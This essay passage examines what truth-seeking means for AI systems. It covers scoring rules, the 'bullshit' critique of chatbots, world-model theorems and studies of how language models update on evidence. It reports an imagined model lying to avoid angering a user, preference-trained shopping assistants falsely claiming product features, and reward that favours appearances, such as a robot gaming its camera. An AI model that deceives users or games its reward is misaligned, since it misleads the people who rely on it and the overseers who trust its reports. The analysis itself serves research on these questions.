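AI systems cannot be perfectly truthful, and examiners do not know every truth either. Evans and colleagues therefore propose a rule against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognize as such. The rule would apply regardless of why the system made the statement.

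Their standard is deliberately narrow, and a system can meet it while misleading people. The statement "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" may be true and still deceive an investor if the speaker leaves out the fund's high risks. Evans and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which they call truthfulness amplification. The investor can ask whether a trusted third party would judge the statement misleading, and a truthful system would have to answer correctly or decline to answer.

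A harder problem is that the examiner's knowledge limits how well the rule can work. An examiner who is sure of something false will mark the true answer as negligent. Evans and colleagues recognize this risk and want systems to be free to propose unorthodox theories. Honesty has an advantage here, because an examiner who could read a system's beliefs could judge its honesty without knowing whether those beliefs were right. Evans and colleagues expect certificates of honesty to form part of a good standard, but they object to relying on honesty alone.

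Bernard Williams drew a related distinction in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), though he was writing about people. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he offers an account of the value of truth instead of a theory of what truth is. In *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities*, Levine quotes his description of the virtues of truth as qualities shown in "wanting to know the truth, in finding it out, and in telling it".

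Williams reduces these to two virtues, Accuracy and Sincerity. Accuracy is a disposition to take care over what one believes, so it is closer to truth-seeking than to being correct. Sincerity is close to honesty. A gossip who believes every rumour and repeats it in good faith has Sincerity without Accuracy, while a good spy finds out the truth carefully but deceives others. A rule about what AI systems may state gives them some reason to check what they say, but they can also comply by saying little, and the rule doesn't require them to find out anything new.

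### A question asked in 1543

In *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, AI researcher Tianyi Qiu uses an imaginary chatbot to separate honesty from truth-seeking. In 1543, just after Copernicus has published his book arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun, a clergyman asks LatGPT, a model trained on vast amounts of church text, whether Copernicus is right. LatGPT writes out private reasoning before it answers, as many current models do. Qiu imagines three versions of the exchange.

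In the first case, LatGPT reasons that heliocentrism is probably correct but that the clergyman will be angry to hear it, so it dishonestly answers that heliocentrism is false.

In the second case, LatGPT reasons that heliocentrism must be false because it contradicts the Pope's announcements, and says so. This is honest but not truth-seeking, because LatGPT has only repeated what its training taught it.

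In the third case, it reasons that astronomical observations are a better guide to the heavens than the Pope is, and that heliocentrism fits past observations better but still has to be tested on new ones. It answers that heliocentrism might be true, depending on how well the theory predicts future observations. Qiu counts this as both honest and truth-seeking.

The first two replies to the clergyman are identical, so a test that scored only the answers would mark both wrong without distinguishing the liar from the believer. The two errors also have to be corrected differently, because the liar needs to say what they really believe, while the believer needs to reconsider the belief itself.

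This example simplifies the history. The Church did not act against heliocentrism until 1616, and Copernicus's predictions of where the planets would appear were not clearly better than those of the old Earth-centred system. If anything, that strengthens the case for the third reply. Moderate confidence in heliocentrism was about right on the evidence available in 1543, and a model that immediately became certain of it would have been right by luck.

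Qiu uses this example to define truth-seeking in a language model as the ability to challenge its own parametric beliefs (those that training has stored in its weights) through reasoning. This definition captures what is wrong with the second LatGPT, while honesty and truthfulness do not. Honesty doesn't require the model to question its belief, and an examiner in 1543 who shared that belief would have called its answer truthful.

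Qiu admits that the definition doesn't specify when a model should challenge its beliefs. It can't do so every time. If a user presents a neat proof that 1 equals 2, which depends on a hidden division by zero, a model that revises its arithmetic is gullible. Qiu considers adding that a model should change its beliefs only when the change is toward the truth, but finds that this raises the question of how to define truth. It could mean power to predict observations, a match with some fundamental reality, or surviving attempts at refutation. He thinks all of these are hard to apply in machine learning outside fields like mathematics, and that truth-seeking matters most in those other fields.

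The qualification also gives a model nothing to act on, because a model deciding whether to reconsider a belief does not yet know what is true. It would count a lucky guess as truth-seeking but exclude a careful inquiry misled by planted evidence.

Qiu therefore approaches the matter from the other side and lists seven things that truth-seeking is not:

1. *Concealing conceptual confusion*: dwelling on technical detail to hide a gap in the basic ideas.
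2. *Over-optimizing for acceptability*: avoiding relevant facts because somebody might take offence.
3. *Parroting common wisdom*: applying familiar ideas to a problem whether or not they fit it.
4. *Confirmation bias*: reasoning that tends to end in stronger agreement with what the model already believed.
5. *Latent sycophancy*: letting a user's stated opinion shape the reasoning itself as well as the answer.
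6. *Inconsistent beliefs*: giving answers to different questions that do not fit together.
7. *Lack of verifiability*: writing so vaguely that nothing could prove the statement wrong.

Confirmation bias has the clearest theory behind it. Someone who expects an argument to raise their credence in a claim should raise it already, so you can't predict how a good reasoner will change their mind from what they currently believe. The Martingale Score is a test based on this principle.

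Some of the other items are less secure. Consistency is a good sign only up to a point, because a coherent set of beliefs can be false, as the murder story about Jane Austen showed. A system could also be free of all seven faults without ever making an observation. Reasoning alone could not have settled the question in 1543. One of the two main steps came in 1610, when Galileo pointed a telescope at Venus and saw phases that the old system could not produce. The other was Kepler's years of calculation, which depended on Tycho Brahe's measurements of Mars. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), which Qiu co-authored, uses a wider notion that includes seeking evidence and trial and error, and this notion fits the history better.

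Qiu's own experiments suggest that the seven faults are largely separate, since training a model to avoid one seldom fixed another. If so, "truth-seeking" may describe a set of different skills, as "athletic" does.

### A score for honest credences

When a system states a probability for an event, an examiner who later learns whether the event happened can measure the forecast's accuracy with the Brier score. The score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 scores 0.3², or 0.09, if it rains and 0.7², or 0.49, if it stays dry.

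Now suppose the forecaster's real credence in rain is 0.7. By her own lights, reporting 0.7 carries an expected penalty of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she exaggerates and reports 1, she expects 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. If she plays safe and reports 0.5, she expects 0.25. In general, for a credence *p* and a report *r*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The report affects only the second term, which is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's real credence gives the best expected score. The Brier score is *strictly* proper because every other report gives a worse expected score.

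Some scoring rules look sensible but are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the gap between the forecast and the outcome, rather than the square of that gap. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 would then have an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so she does best by claiming a certainty she doesn't have. A developer who trained a model with this rule would be training it to overstate its certainty, and might not notice, because the rule seems to penalize only being wrong.

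| Report, when the real credence is 0.7 | Expected squared error (Brier) | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score also rewards looking for evidence. A system with a credence of 0.5 in a claim has an expected penalty of 0.25. If it runs a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, its credence becomes 0.8 or 0.2, and its expected penalty falls to 0.16 either way. The system should run the test as long as the resources it uses are worth less than the 0.09 reduction in penalty. One rule can therefore encourage both honest reports and further inquiry, which makes it a reasonable formal core for truth-seeking.

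The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is also strictly proper, but it elicits the model's credences about what a writer will put next. A proper scoring rule makes a system report its credences about what the answer key says, even where the key is wrong.

### What no score settles

The Brier score gives trivial and important questions equal weight. A system that starts with a credence of 0.5 and becomes certain whether a lawn has an odd number of blades of grass improves its expected score by 0.25, the same amount it would gain by finding out whether a drug cures malaria. If the system can choose its own questions, it may do best to avoid hard ones and answer easy sums, since the expected penalty is only about 0.01 for each sum it is 99% sure of. A developer can give some questions more weight than others, but has to choose the weights by judging what matters, because a proper scoring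 rule works equally well with any of them.

Musk's argument from curiosity has the same problem, because the rules for forming accurate beliefs give no reason to study people rather than grass.

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James drew a second distinction, between the aim of believing what is true and the aim of avoiding false beliefs. Someone who believes everything will hold every truth, along with every falsehood, and someone who believes nothing will never be wrong. James was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought this reflected an excessive fear of being duped, and that a person may reasonably risk some error for a truth worth having.

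Suppose a system can answer a question or say "I don't know". A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *w* points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. The system should answer if its credence in its best answer is above *w*/(1 + *w*), which is 0.5 when an error loses 1 point and 0.8 when it loses 4. Under these two penalties, one system could answer and another decline with the same evidence and the same credence of 0.7, without either making a mistake about the facts. A doctor asking about a dose probably wants the higher threshold, while a scientist looking for ideas to test may prefer the lower one.

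Having systems report credences and leave the decision to the user helps, and is probably the best policy where users can handle probabilities. But whoever designs the scoring rule still has to make the choice. If a system gives a false claim a probability of 0.99, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. If it gives the claim 0.999, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, while the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.9. Both rules are strictly proper, but they can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders because the logarithmic rule penalizes confident errors much more heavily.

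A score also gives only limited help with the question Qiu left open, of when a system should challenge its own beliefs. The natural rule is to do so when the expected improvement in its score is worth the effort, but this gives a system little reason to check a false belief it holds confidently. A system with a credence of 0.7 can expect to gain up to 0.21 from settling a question, compared with at most about 0.01 for a system with a credence of 0.99. If the second LatGPT is 99% sure that the Earth stands still, it will expect to gain almost nothing from checking and will go on being wrong.

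A check on a belief has to come from outside that belief. If a system can see that only 80% of the claims it made with 99% confidence turned out to be true, it has a reason to doubt its other claims of that kind, including ones it feels certain about. To see this, it needs a record of its claims on questions that someone has since settled. Such records are scarce in philosophy and ethics, the subjects Qiu cares about most, so this approach is weakest there.

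### Whether a machine can seek the truth at all

Some philosophers would say that all this gives language models too much credit. In *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Fisher (2024), a philosopher of language, gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a crowd that its people make the town the wonderful place it is, without knowing or caring whether they do. Frankfurt thought this indifference made bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are".

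In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to chatbots in a paper called *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to whether what it says is true. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths, and if it does have intentions, its design shows that it intends to produce text that sounds like a person's. They accept that true sentences are often likely ones, so a chatbot will do better than chance, but they point out that the same goes for a good human bullshitter. They call this indifference "soft" bullshit, and reserve "hard" bullshit for cases where the speaker also means to deceive people about what it is up to.

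If "ChatGPT is bullshit" is right, "truth-seeking AI" is close to a contradiction, at least for language models. But if having no intention to convey truths were enough to make something a bullshitter, a rock would be one too. The paper acknowledges this objection and replies that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like claims about the world. Fisher answers that looking like a speaker isn't enough. The wind in the trees may make a sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. If models have no minds, they don't say anything, and so cannot be indifferent to the truth of what they say.

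The second branch fits pretraining best. It fits less well when developers reward a model only if its code runs or its sum is correct, because a convincing wrong answer then gets no reward.

Fisher judges models by their procedures rather than their attitudes. On her definition, a model engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it responds to a request for facts without assessing whether its answer is true. A model that freely generates the next word does this. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT supplied details including a date and a garden party. In November it answered the same question by saying that there was no record of the incident. Fisher first thought that it might have begun to check its answers, though she adds that other users could still get the false story.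 The example shows what a check would achieve, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT had one. In her view, a model stops bullshitting if it compares its draft with outside sources or passes the question to a program that looks up the answer.

This standard is easy to meet. Fisher says the sources need not be good, because a person who relies on poor evidence is mistaken, not a bullshitter. The second LatGPT could meet the standard by looking up the Pope's announcements before every answer. Seeking truth requires caring enough about it to check, but the choice of sources also matters a great deal.

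Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Fisher and other critics have not met Hicks and his co-authors fully on their own terms. His own rebuttal depends on what it means for an artefact to have a function. Function is also central to *The Polite Liar* (2025), which reaches the opposite conclusion. According to that paper, any process that rewards assertions for sounding convincing, regardless of their accuracy, produces bullshit, even without a bullshitter. If that is right, though, the charge depends on what the process rewards. Marking the same model by its Brier score would reward accuracy.

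On this view, indifference to truth can be measured and changed. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured it by comparing what a model asserts with the probability it gives the same statement in a multiple-choice question, which they treat as its internal belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two. Suppose a model assigns four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is about 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs and the index is 1. A systematic liar, which denies the first two and asserts the others, also scores about 0.01. This fits Frankfurt's account, since the liar's words depend on the truth as much as the honest speaker's do.

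"Machine Bullshit" reports tests of two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as shopping assistants, before and after preference training aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, the share of replies claiming that it did rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the assistant had been told that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The paper's Bullshit Index, which is higher when a model's claims depend less on its beliefs, rose by about 0.29. The models' multiple-choice answers, used to measure those beliefs, changed much less, so the models seem to have kept track of the facts but stopped reporting them.

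These models are small by current standards, and the trainers rewarded an unusually crude goal. Multiple-choice probabilities are only one way to measure a model's beliefs, and Liang and colleagues call these probabilities internal although they come from the model's answers. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models are by nature indifferent to truth, because training would then have had little concern for truth to erode.

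The index only compares a model's claims with its beliefs, so it doesn't detect false beliefs. A model that sincerely repeated the errors in its training data would score near zero, making it free of bullshit in this sense but not a truth-seeker.

A machine can seek truth in a functional sense if it gathers evidence, changes its beliefs according to what it finds, and would have reached a different conclusion if the facts had been different. None of this requires it to care about anything. People who think that seeking requires caring may prefer another word, and caring can make a practical difference. A person who cares about the truth will sometimes keep checking even when it takes a lot of effort and no one is watching. A machine's checking depends on how its training or task rewarded accuracy, so it may stop where error is rewarded more.

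## Whether capable systems are pushed toward accurate beliefs

The second premise is that a machine's mistakes usually lower its reward, which matters if rewards determine how hard it checks its beliefs. A system that pursues goals has to act in the world, and mistakes about the world make its actions fail. A delivery robot that is wrong about where the stairs are can fall down them, whatever it is delivering. This argument is instrumental because it treats true beliefs as tools for achieving goals. If the argument works, developers can get accurate beliefs by training a system to succeed at hard tasks, without training it for truth as such.

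### The value of free evidence

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it acts. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

Suppose a bet pays 10 if a hypothesis H is true and loses 10 if it is false. For an agent with a credence of 0.6 in H, accepting the bet has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so the agent should accept. If the agent can first run a free and perfect test of H, it will accept and win 10 with probability 0.6, and otherwise decline and lose nothing. The opportunity is then worth 6. Even a test that is right 80% of the time would raise the expected value from 2 to 4.

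The proof generalizes this. An agent that sees the evidence before acting can pick the best act for each test result, while one that doesn't must pick a single act for all of them. Since the agent with the evidence can still pick the same act every time, having the choice cannot lower its expected utility. The choice adds nothing if one act is best whatever the result. If the bet paid 10 when H was true and 1 when H was false, the agent should accept it either way, so the test would be worthless to it.

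In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" as it stands and looks for the error in the proof's assumptions. The most obvious assumption is that the evidence is free. The perfect test adds 4 to the value of the bet, so an agent should not pay 5 for the test.

Another assumption is that the agent's choices don't change how likely each state of the world is. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that this can fail in games against other players, where more information can lower expected utility. If the person offering the bet sees the agent run the test and withdraws the offer, a bet worth 2 becomes worth nothing. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, calls it Bayesian "lore" that all such exceptions hide a cost of learning, which here would be the lost offer. Counting that cost preserves the principle, but the agent then has to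 account for the reactions of everyone who might notice what it has learned.

The agent must also update properly. If it read the test backwards, it would accept the bet only when H was false, and its expected result would fall from 2 to −4. Good assumed that agents conditionalize, which means that when they learn some evidence, they adopt the credences they previously had supposing that evidence was true. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to agents whose evidence is itself uncertain. But Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it fails for some agents with imprecise credences, such as "somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7".

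The expected values in the theorem also depend on the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that is confident of something false, like the second LatGPT, will expect very little benefit from evidence that could correct the error.

### How an agent's choices reveal what it has learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning information that can be used to predict what follows from an action. Unlike Good's argument, the proof starts from the agent's performance and does not assume that the agent is rational.

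The result resembles the good-regulator theorem of 1970, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that theorem could be a policy of doing the same thing in every situation, which predicts nothing. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) groups the newer theorem with several other recent ones, including a proof that an agent that copes with many interventions on its environment must have learned roughly what causes what in that environment.

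In this setting, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. For each state and action, there is a fixed probability *P* of moving to each next state. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal may also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer. The agent has a failure rate *d* if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *d*) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

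Suppose researchers want to find out what a robot has learned about a sticky door. They let it choose between two goals for ten pushes, having the door open *at most r* times or *more than r* times, and its first move commits it to one. They repeat this for different values of *r*. A competent robot will choose "more than" when *r* is 1 and probably "at most" when *r* is 9. If a perfect robot switches at *r* = 7, the researchers can work out from its choices alone that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow this range, and a less reliable robot would widen it because it might switch a little too early or too late.

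Richens and colleagues turn this procedure into an algorithm that recovers an estimate of every *P* from the agent's choices. The error of each estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*))).

| Depth *n* | Failure rate *d* | True probability *P* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.5 | about 0.07 |
| 901 | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.01 | about 0.015 |
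| 22,001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | about 0.001 |

An agent that is far from perfect must still know a lot if its goals are long enough. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 901 needs as accurate a model as one that succeeds nine-tenths as often on goals of depth 101.

The bound is least informative for rare events. When *P* is 0.01, an error of 0.015 is larger than *P*, so the bound allows an agent to treat an event that happens once in a hundred tries as impossible. To guarantee an estimate within a tenth of the true value, the agent would have to handle goals of depth 22,001. Many of the things people most want a system to be right about, such as a drug's fatal side effects, are rare. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, and an agent may know more than its choices show, for instance because it plans badly.

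No real agent performs well on *every* goal up to some depth, so Richens and colleagues also tested a version of their algorithm on agents that violated this assumption. They trained agents on different amounts of experience in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as they learned to handle deeper goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the theorem. This result is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

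By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the transition probabilities from the choices of a myopic agent, one that is optimal only for immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the state it wants, but not how likely. The pressure toward an accurate world model comes from planning over many steps, where small errors add up.

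### Agents that see only part of the world

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, so agents may act partly at random and need not see the true state. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between "at most" and "more than" would always do at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser, at about 0.12 instead of 0.07 for depth 101, a failure rate of 0.1 and a *P* of 0.5.

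Cifuentes admits it seems strange that the theorem covers an agent to which all states look the same. It does because the goals are about what really happens. The robot succeeds if the door opens, even if it cannot see the door and never finds out. Cifuentes points out that if the goals are about the agent's observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

AI training can reward a system for how things look rather than how they are. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera shows a clean floor is under pressure to learn what makes the picture look clean, such as pointing the camera at a clean patch. Preference training rewards answers that look good to raters, so it puts a model under pressure to learn about raters. When the raters can tell right answers from wrong ones, the answers that look good to them are also the correct ones.

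In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) handles partial observation with bets about what an agent will see after a series of actions, and he requires the agent to do well only on average. Suppose the agent's success rate falls 5% short of the best possible, and half of its bets are clear-cut, with the event having a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. By his formula, the agent can put at most about 11% of its probability on the wrong side of those clear-cut bets. Its memory must also distinguish any two histories that call for opposite confident bets, or it would lose too often on one of them. But Nayebi is explicit that the requirement covers only the bets, and no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must track distinctions its goals never test.

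### Truths that no goal tests

The robot needs very few accurate beliefs to achieve a goal about a door. It can push the door perfectly whatever it believes about who hung it. Richens and colleagues assume that the future depends only on the present state and the action taken, so how the present state came about makes no difference in their setting. In practice, history matters where the past has left traces that affect what happens next. A system that looks for oil will do better if it knows how rock layers formed, but not if it knows how many sentences Jane Austen wrote on a particular day.

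Capable systems also seem to be pushed toward accurate beliefs about only some abstract truths. To choose between "at most" and "more than", an agent has to get the arithmetic of repeated trials right, and Cifuentes remarks that for his goals this arithmetic is the only thing it must understand. Capable systems are therefore under real pressure to calculate correctly, but it is hard to think of a task that depends on whether the continuum hypothesis is true.

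The theorem is even further from covering moral beliefs. A complete set of transition probabilities would include what happens to a person if the robot pushes them down the stairs, but not whether the robot should do it. If there are moral facts, an agent could satisfy the theorem perfectly and know none of them.

The theorem also does not establish whether the agent will tell people the truth. It shows that the agent's actions contain information about the world, but Richens and colleagues say it does not show how the agent uses that information, or whether the agent knows things in any deeper sense. An agent with an excellent world model may serve its goal better by saying something false, as with the investment firm that misleads its rivals.

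A defender of the premise can answer that truths are connected. The proof by Richens and colleagues requires an agent to succeed at only a small set of simple goals. An agent that can do this has, in principle, the information needed for any task in the same environment. Learning a few things well could therefore help a system answer many other questions, including ones that nobody tested. That is plausible for physics and engineering, where the same laws apply to tested and untested cases, but less plausible for questions whose answers don't affect the tested ones.

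### Evolution and true belief

Evolution raises an older version of the same puzzle, because natural selection also rewards success. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in the 1990s that this gives no assurance of true beliefs, since a belief affects survival only through behaviour. He imagined a prehistoric man, Paul, who must run from a tiger to survive. Paul might run because he believes that tigers are dangerous and wants to live. He would also survive if he thought the tiger was a friendly cat, wanted to pet it, and believed that the best way to pet it was to run away.

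Plantinga was arguing against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He argued that someone who accepts both naturalism and evolution has a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including those two. Whether or not one accepts that conclusion, one can apply his reasoning to a machine, with training in place of evolution.

The usual reply is that Paul's false beliefs work in only one situation. If he wanted his daughter to have a friendly animal for company, he would leave her with the tiger. He would need another false belief to prevent that, and another for each new situation, whereas true beliefs lead to sensible actions whatever the goal. The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports this reply, since it shows that an agent with many goals needs accurate predictions.

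In a better example from Plantinga, Paul thinks that everything around him is a witch. He believes that one witch is good to eat and another bites. If there are no witches, these beliefs are all false, yet he still eats and flees at the right times. Researchers who gave Paul either-or goals would recover the correct probabilities from his choices without ever learning that he believes in witches. The reply therefore shows that the part of his beliefs that guides his predictions is accurate. It doesn't rule out false additions that don't affect what he expects to happen, and a machine's views on religion, metaphysics or ethics might be such additions.

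The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman makes a related claim about perception, known as "fitness beats truth". In simulations he published with Justin Mark and Brian Marion in 2010, creatures that perceived how much of a resource was present competed with creatures that perceived only how good that amount was for them. When too much of the resource was as bad as too little, the creatures that perceived only the benefit often drove the others to extinction.

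For example, suppose a pool is equally likely to hold any amount of water from 0 to 100 litres, and 50 is ideal. A pool's payoff is 50 minus its distance in litres from the ideal. A creature's eyes can sort pools into only two classes. If the classes are "less than 50" and "more than 50", both have an average payoff of 25, so its eyes don't help it choose. If they are "middling" (25 to 75 litres) and "extreme" (the rest), middling pools average 37.5 and extreme ones 12.5. A creature that sorts pools the second way can therefore get a higher payoff, although its eyes cannot tell an empty pool from a full one.

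But the second creature wins because it has one fixed need. Suppose a drought comes and the best pool is now the largest. The second creature can only tell middling pools from extreme ones, and both kinds hold 50 litres on average, so its eyesight no longer helps it choose. The first creature can head for pools that average 75. The second creature, though tuned to fitness, was also perceiving a fact about each pool, which was how well it suited the creature's needs at the time. The simulations are good evidence that a system with limited resources and a narrow reward will learn about the reward and little else, but much weaker evidence about systems that have to serve many different goals.

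A system trained on a broad range of tasks could still be accurate wherever its reward depends on accuracy and careless elsewhere. A route planner scored on arrival times will learn about traffic but may have false beliefs about which roads are scenic. Reward can also favour error, as it did for the shopping assistants that learned to claim features a product lacked. More capable systems will face wider tests, and one accurate model eventually takes fewer resources to maintain than many separate rules of thumb. This is a strong reason to expect accuracy where mistakes cause failures that somebody or something detects, but a wider range of tasks adds no push toward the truth where failures go undetected.

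### Predicting what people write

Language models face this pressure in an unusual form, because pretraining rewards them for predicting text. The model must assign a probability to every token, and a proper scoring rule scores it, so the model is under strong pressure to learn accurate probabilities, though these are probabilities of what people write. The result about myopic agents therefore does not imply that a system scored one token at a time need not learn any probabilities.

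Suppose that three-quarters of the writers who discuss whether astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China say, correctly, that they can't, and a quarter say that they can. A model that gives "can't" a probability of 0.99 has an average penalty of about 1.16, more than double the penalty of about 0.56 for a model that gives it 0.75, matching the writers.

The model can do better still by working out who is writing. An astronaut's memoir will probably get the matter right, and a list of amazing facts may well get it wrong. A model that could tell the two kinds of writer apart perfectly would have a penalty close to zero. Pretraining thus rewards an accurate model of writers, including their mistakes, jokes and lies.

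Predicting text well often depends largely on knowing the truth. A model needs something like the actual tides to predict the next line of a tide table, and being able to run a program helps it predict the output shown in a manual. Careful writers on any subject say many different things because those things are true, so knowing the facts helps a model predict many documents. But a popular mistake is as easy to predict as a popular truth, and if every writer makes the same mistake, training on their text won't reward the model for recognizing it.

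Pretraining can therefore give a model a lot of true information without making it tend to state that information. After pretraining, the model sounds like different writers from its training data depending on the prompt and later training.

### Whether larger models update better

If capability pushes systems toward accurate beliefs, more capable models should also handle evidence better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pretrained models from five families, the largest with about 14 billion weights. Its dataset covers ten categories, such as novelists. In one item, the researchers record the probabilities the model gives to William Shakespeare and Jane Austen as continuations of "My favourite author is". They then insert the remark "I prefer reading social observers" and record the probabilities again.

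Bayes' theorem determines how far the remark should shift the model's odds. The researchers calculated the required shift from the probabilities the model itself assigned to the remark after each author's name. If the model rates the remark four times as likely from an admirer of Austen as from an admirer of another author, its odds on Austen over that author should rise fourfold. The researchers compared the required and actual shifts in 6,460 cases and used the correlation between them as the model's coherence score.

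Larger models scored higher, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and scores correlated with the logarithm of model size at 0.906 across all the models. Scores also rose with results on four of six standard ability tests. But every model shifted its odds too little in response to evidence. On a logarithmic scale, even the largest Qwen model shifted on average only about 0.48 as far as required, so evidence that should quadruple the odds would roughly double them.

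The score has limits as a measure of truth-seeking. It treats the probability a model assigns to a string of words as the model's credence, but that probability may not guide the model's behaviour. It also tests only whether a model is consistent with itself, so a model that wrongly associated social observation with Shakespeare could score perfectly while confidently updating in the wrong direction. Imran and colleagues mention earlier research that found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and suggest that a different way of measuring consistency may explain why those results conflict with theirs.

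*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven chat-trained models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, against an outside standard. It gave the models evidence one piece at a time and checked their credences along the way. In the simplest task, a model sees up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next one. A Bayesian who starts by treating every bias as equally likely and sees 15 heads in 20 flips should give the next flip a 16/22 probability of heads, or about 0.73.

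The models usually moved in the right direction, and larger ones distinguished the coins more clearly. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1. This differs from the consistent under-reaction that Imran and colleagues found, perhaps because their models had no chat training, or because remarks about authors are a different kind of evidence from coin flips.

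Over-reaction to evidence is one of the faults that make Good's theorem fail. Suppose the evidence warrants a credence of 0.73, but a system moves to 0.95 and is then offered a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Before the flips, with a credence of 0.5, it would have declined. Now it accepts, so the free evidence has left it with an expected loss of about 2.

A second task tests separately whether a model can find something out and whether it can use what it found. The model sees 50 film ratings from a person who belongs to one of four types, then has to identify the person's type and predict their rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities were from the Bayesian ones, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

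| Model | Distance when identifying the type | Distance when predicting the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type, but their predictions were further from the Bayesian ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the Bayesian calculation used full rating distributions and the models were given only averages. But this disadvantage was the same for models of every size, so it doesn't explain why the larger models' predictions were worse. In a medical task, the larger models also became good at recognizing whether a patient was exaggerating or playing down symptoms, but their judgments of urgency did not reliably improve.

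Both studies used models well below the current frontier, and newer systems that reason at length before answering may do better. So far, greater capability has improved models' understanding of evidence more reliably than their use of it. Samanta and colleagues found that models judging a personal quarrel were less likely to blame one party when that person told them the story than when they received the same facts as a neutral report. The larger models corrected some of this bias as they received more facts, but not all of it.

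## Whether agreement between systems is a sign of truth

People who can't check an answer themselves may ask three chatbots and trust the answer if all three agree. They rely on the third premise, that systems under pressure to be accurate reach the same picture of the world. They also assume that the systems would not agree as readily on a mistake.

### When opinions merge

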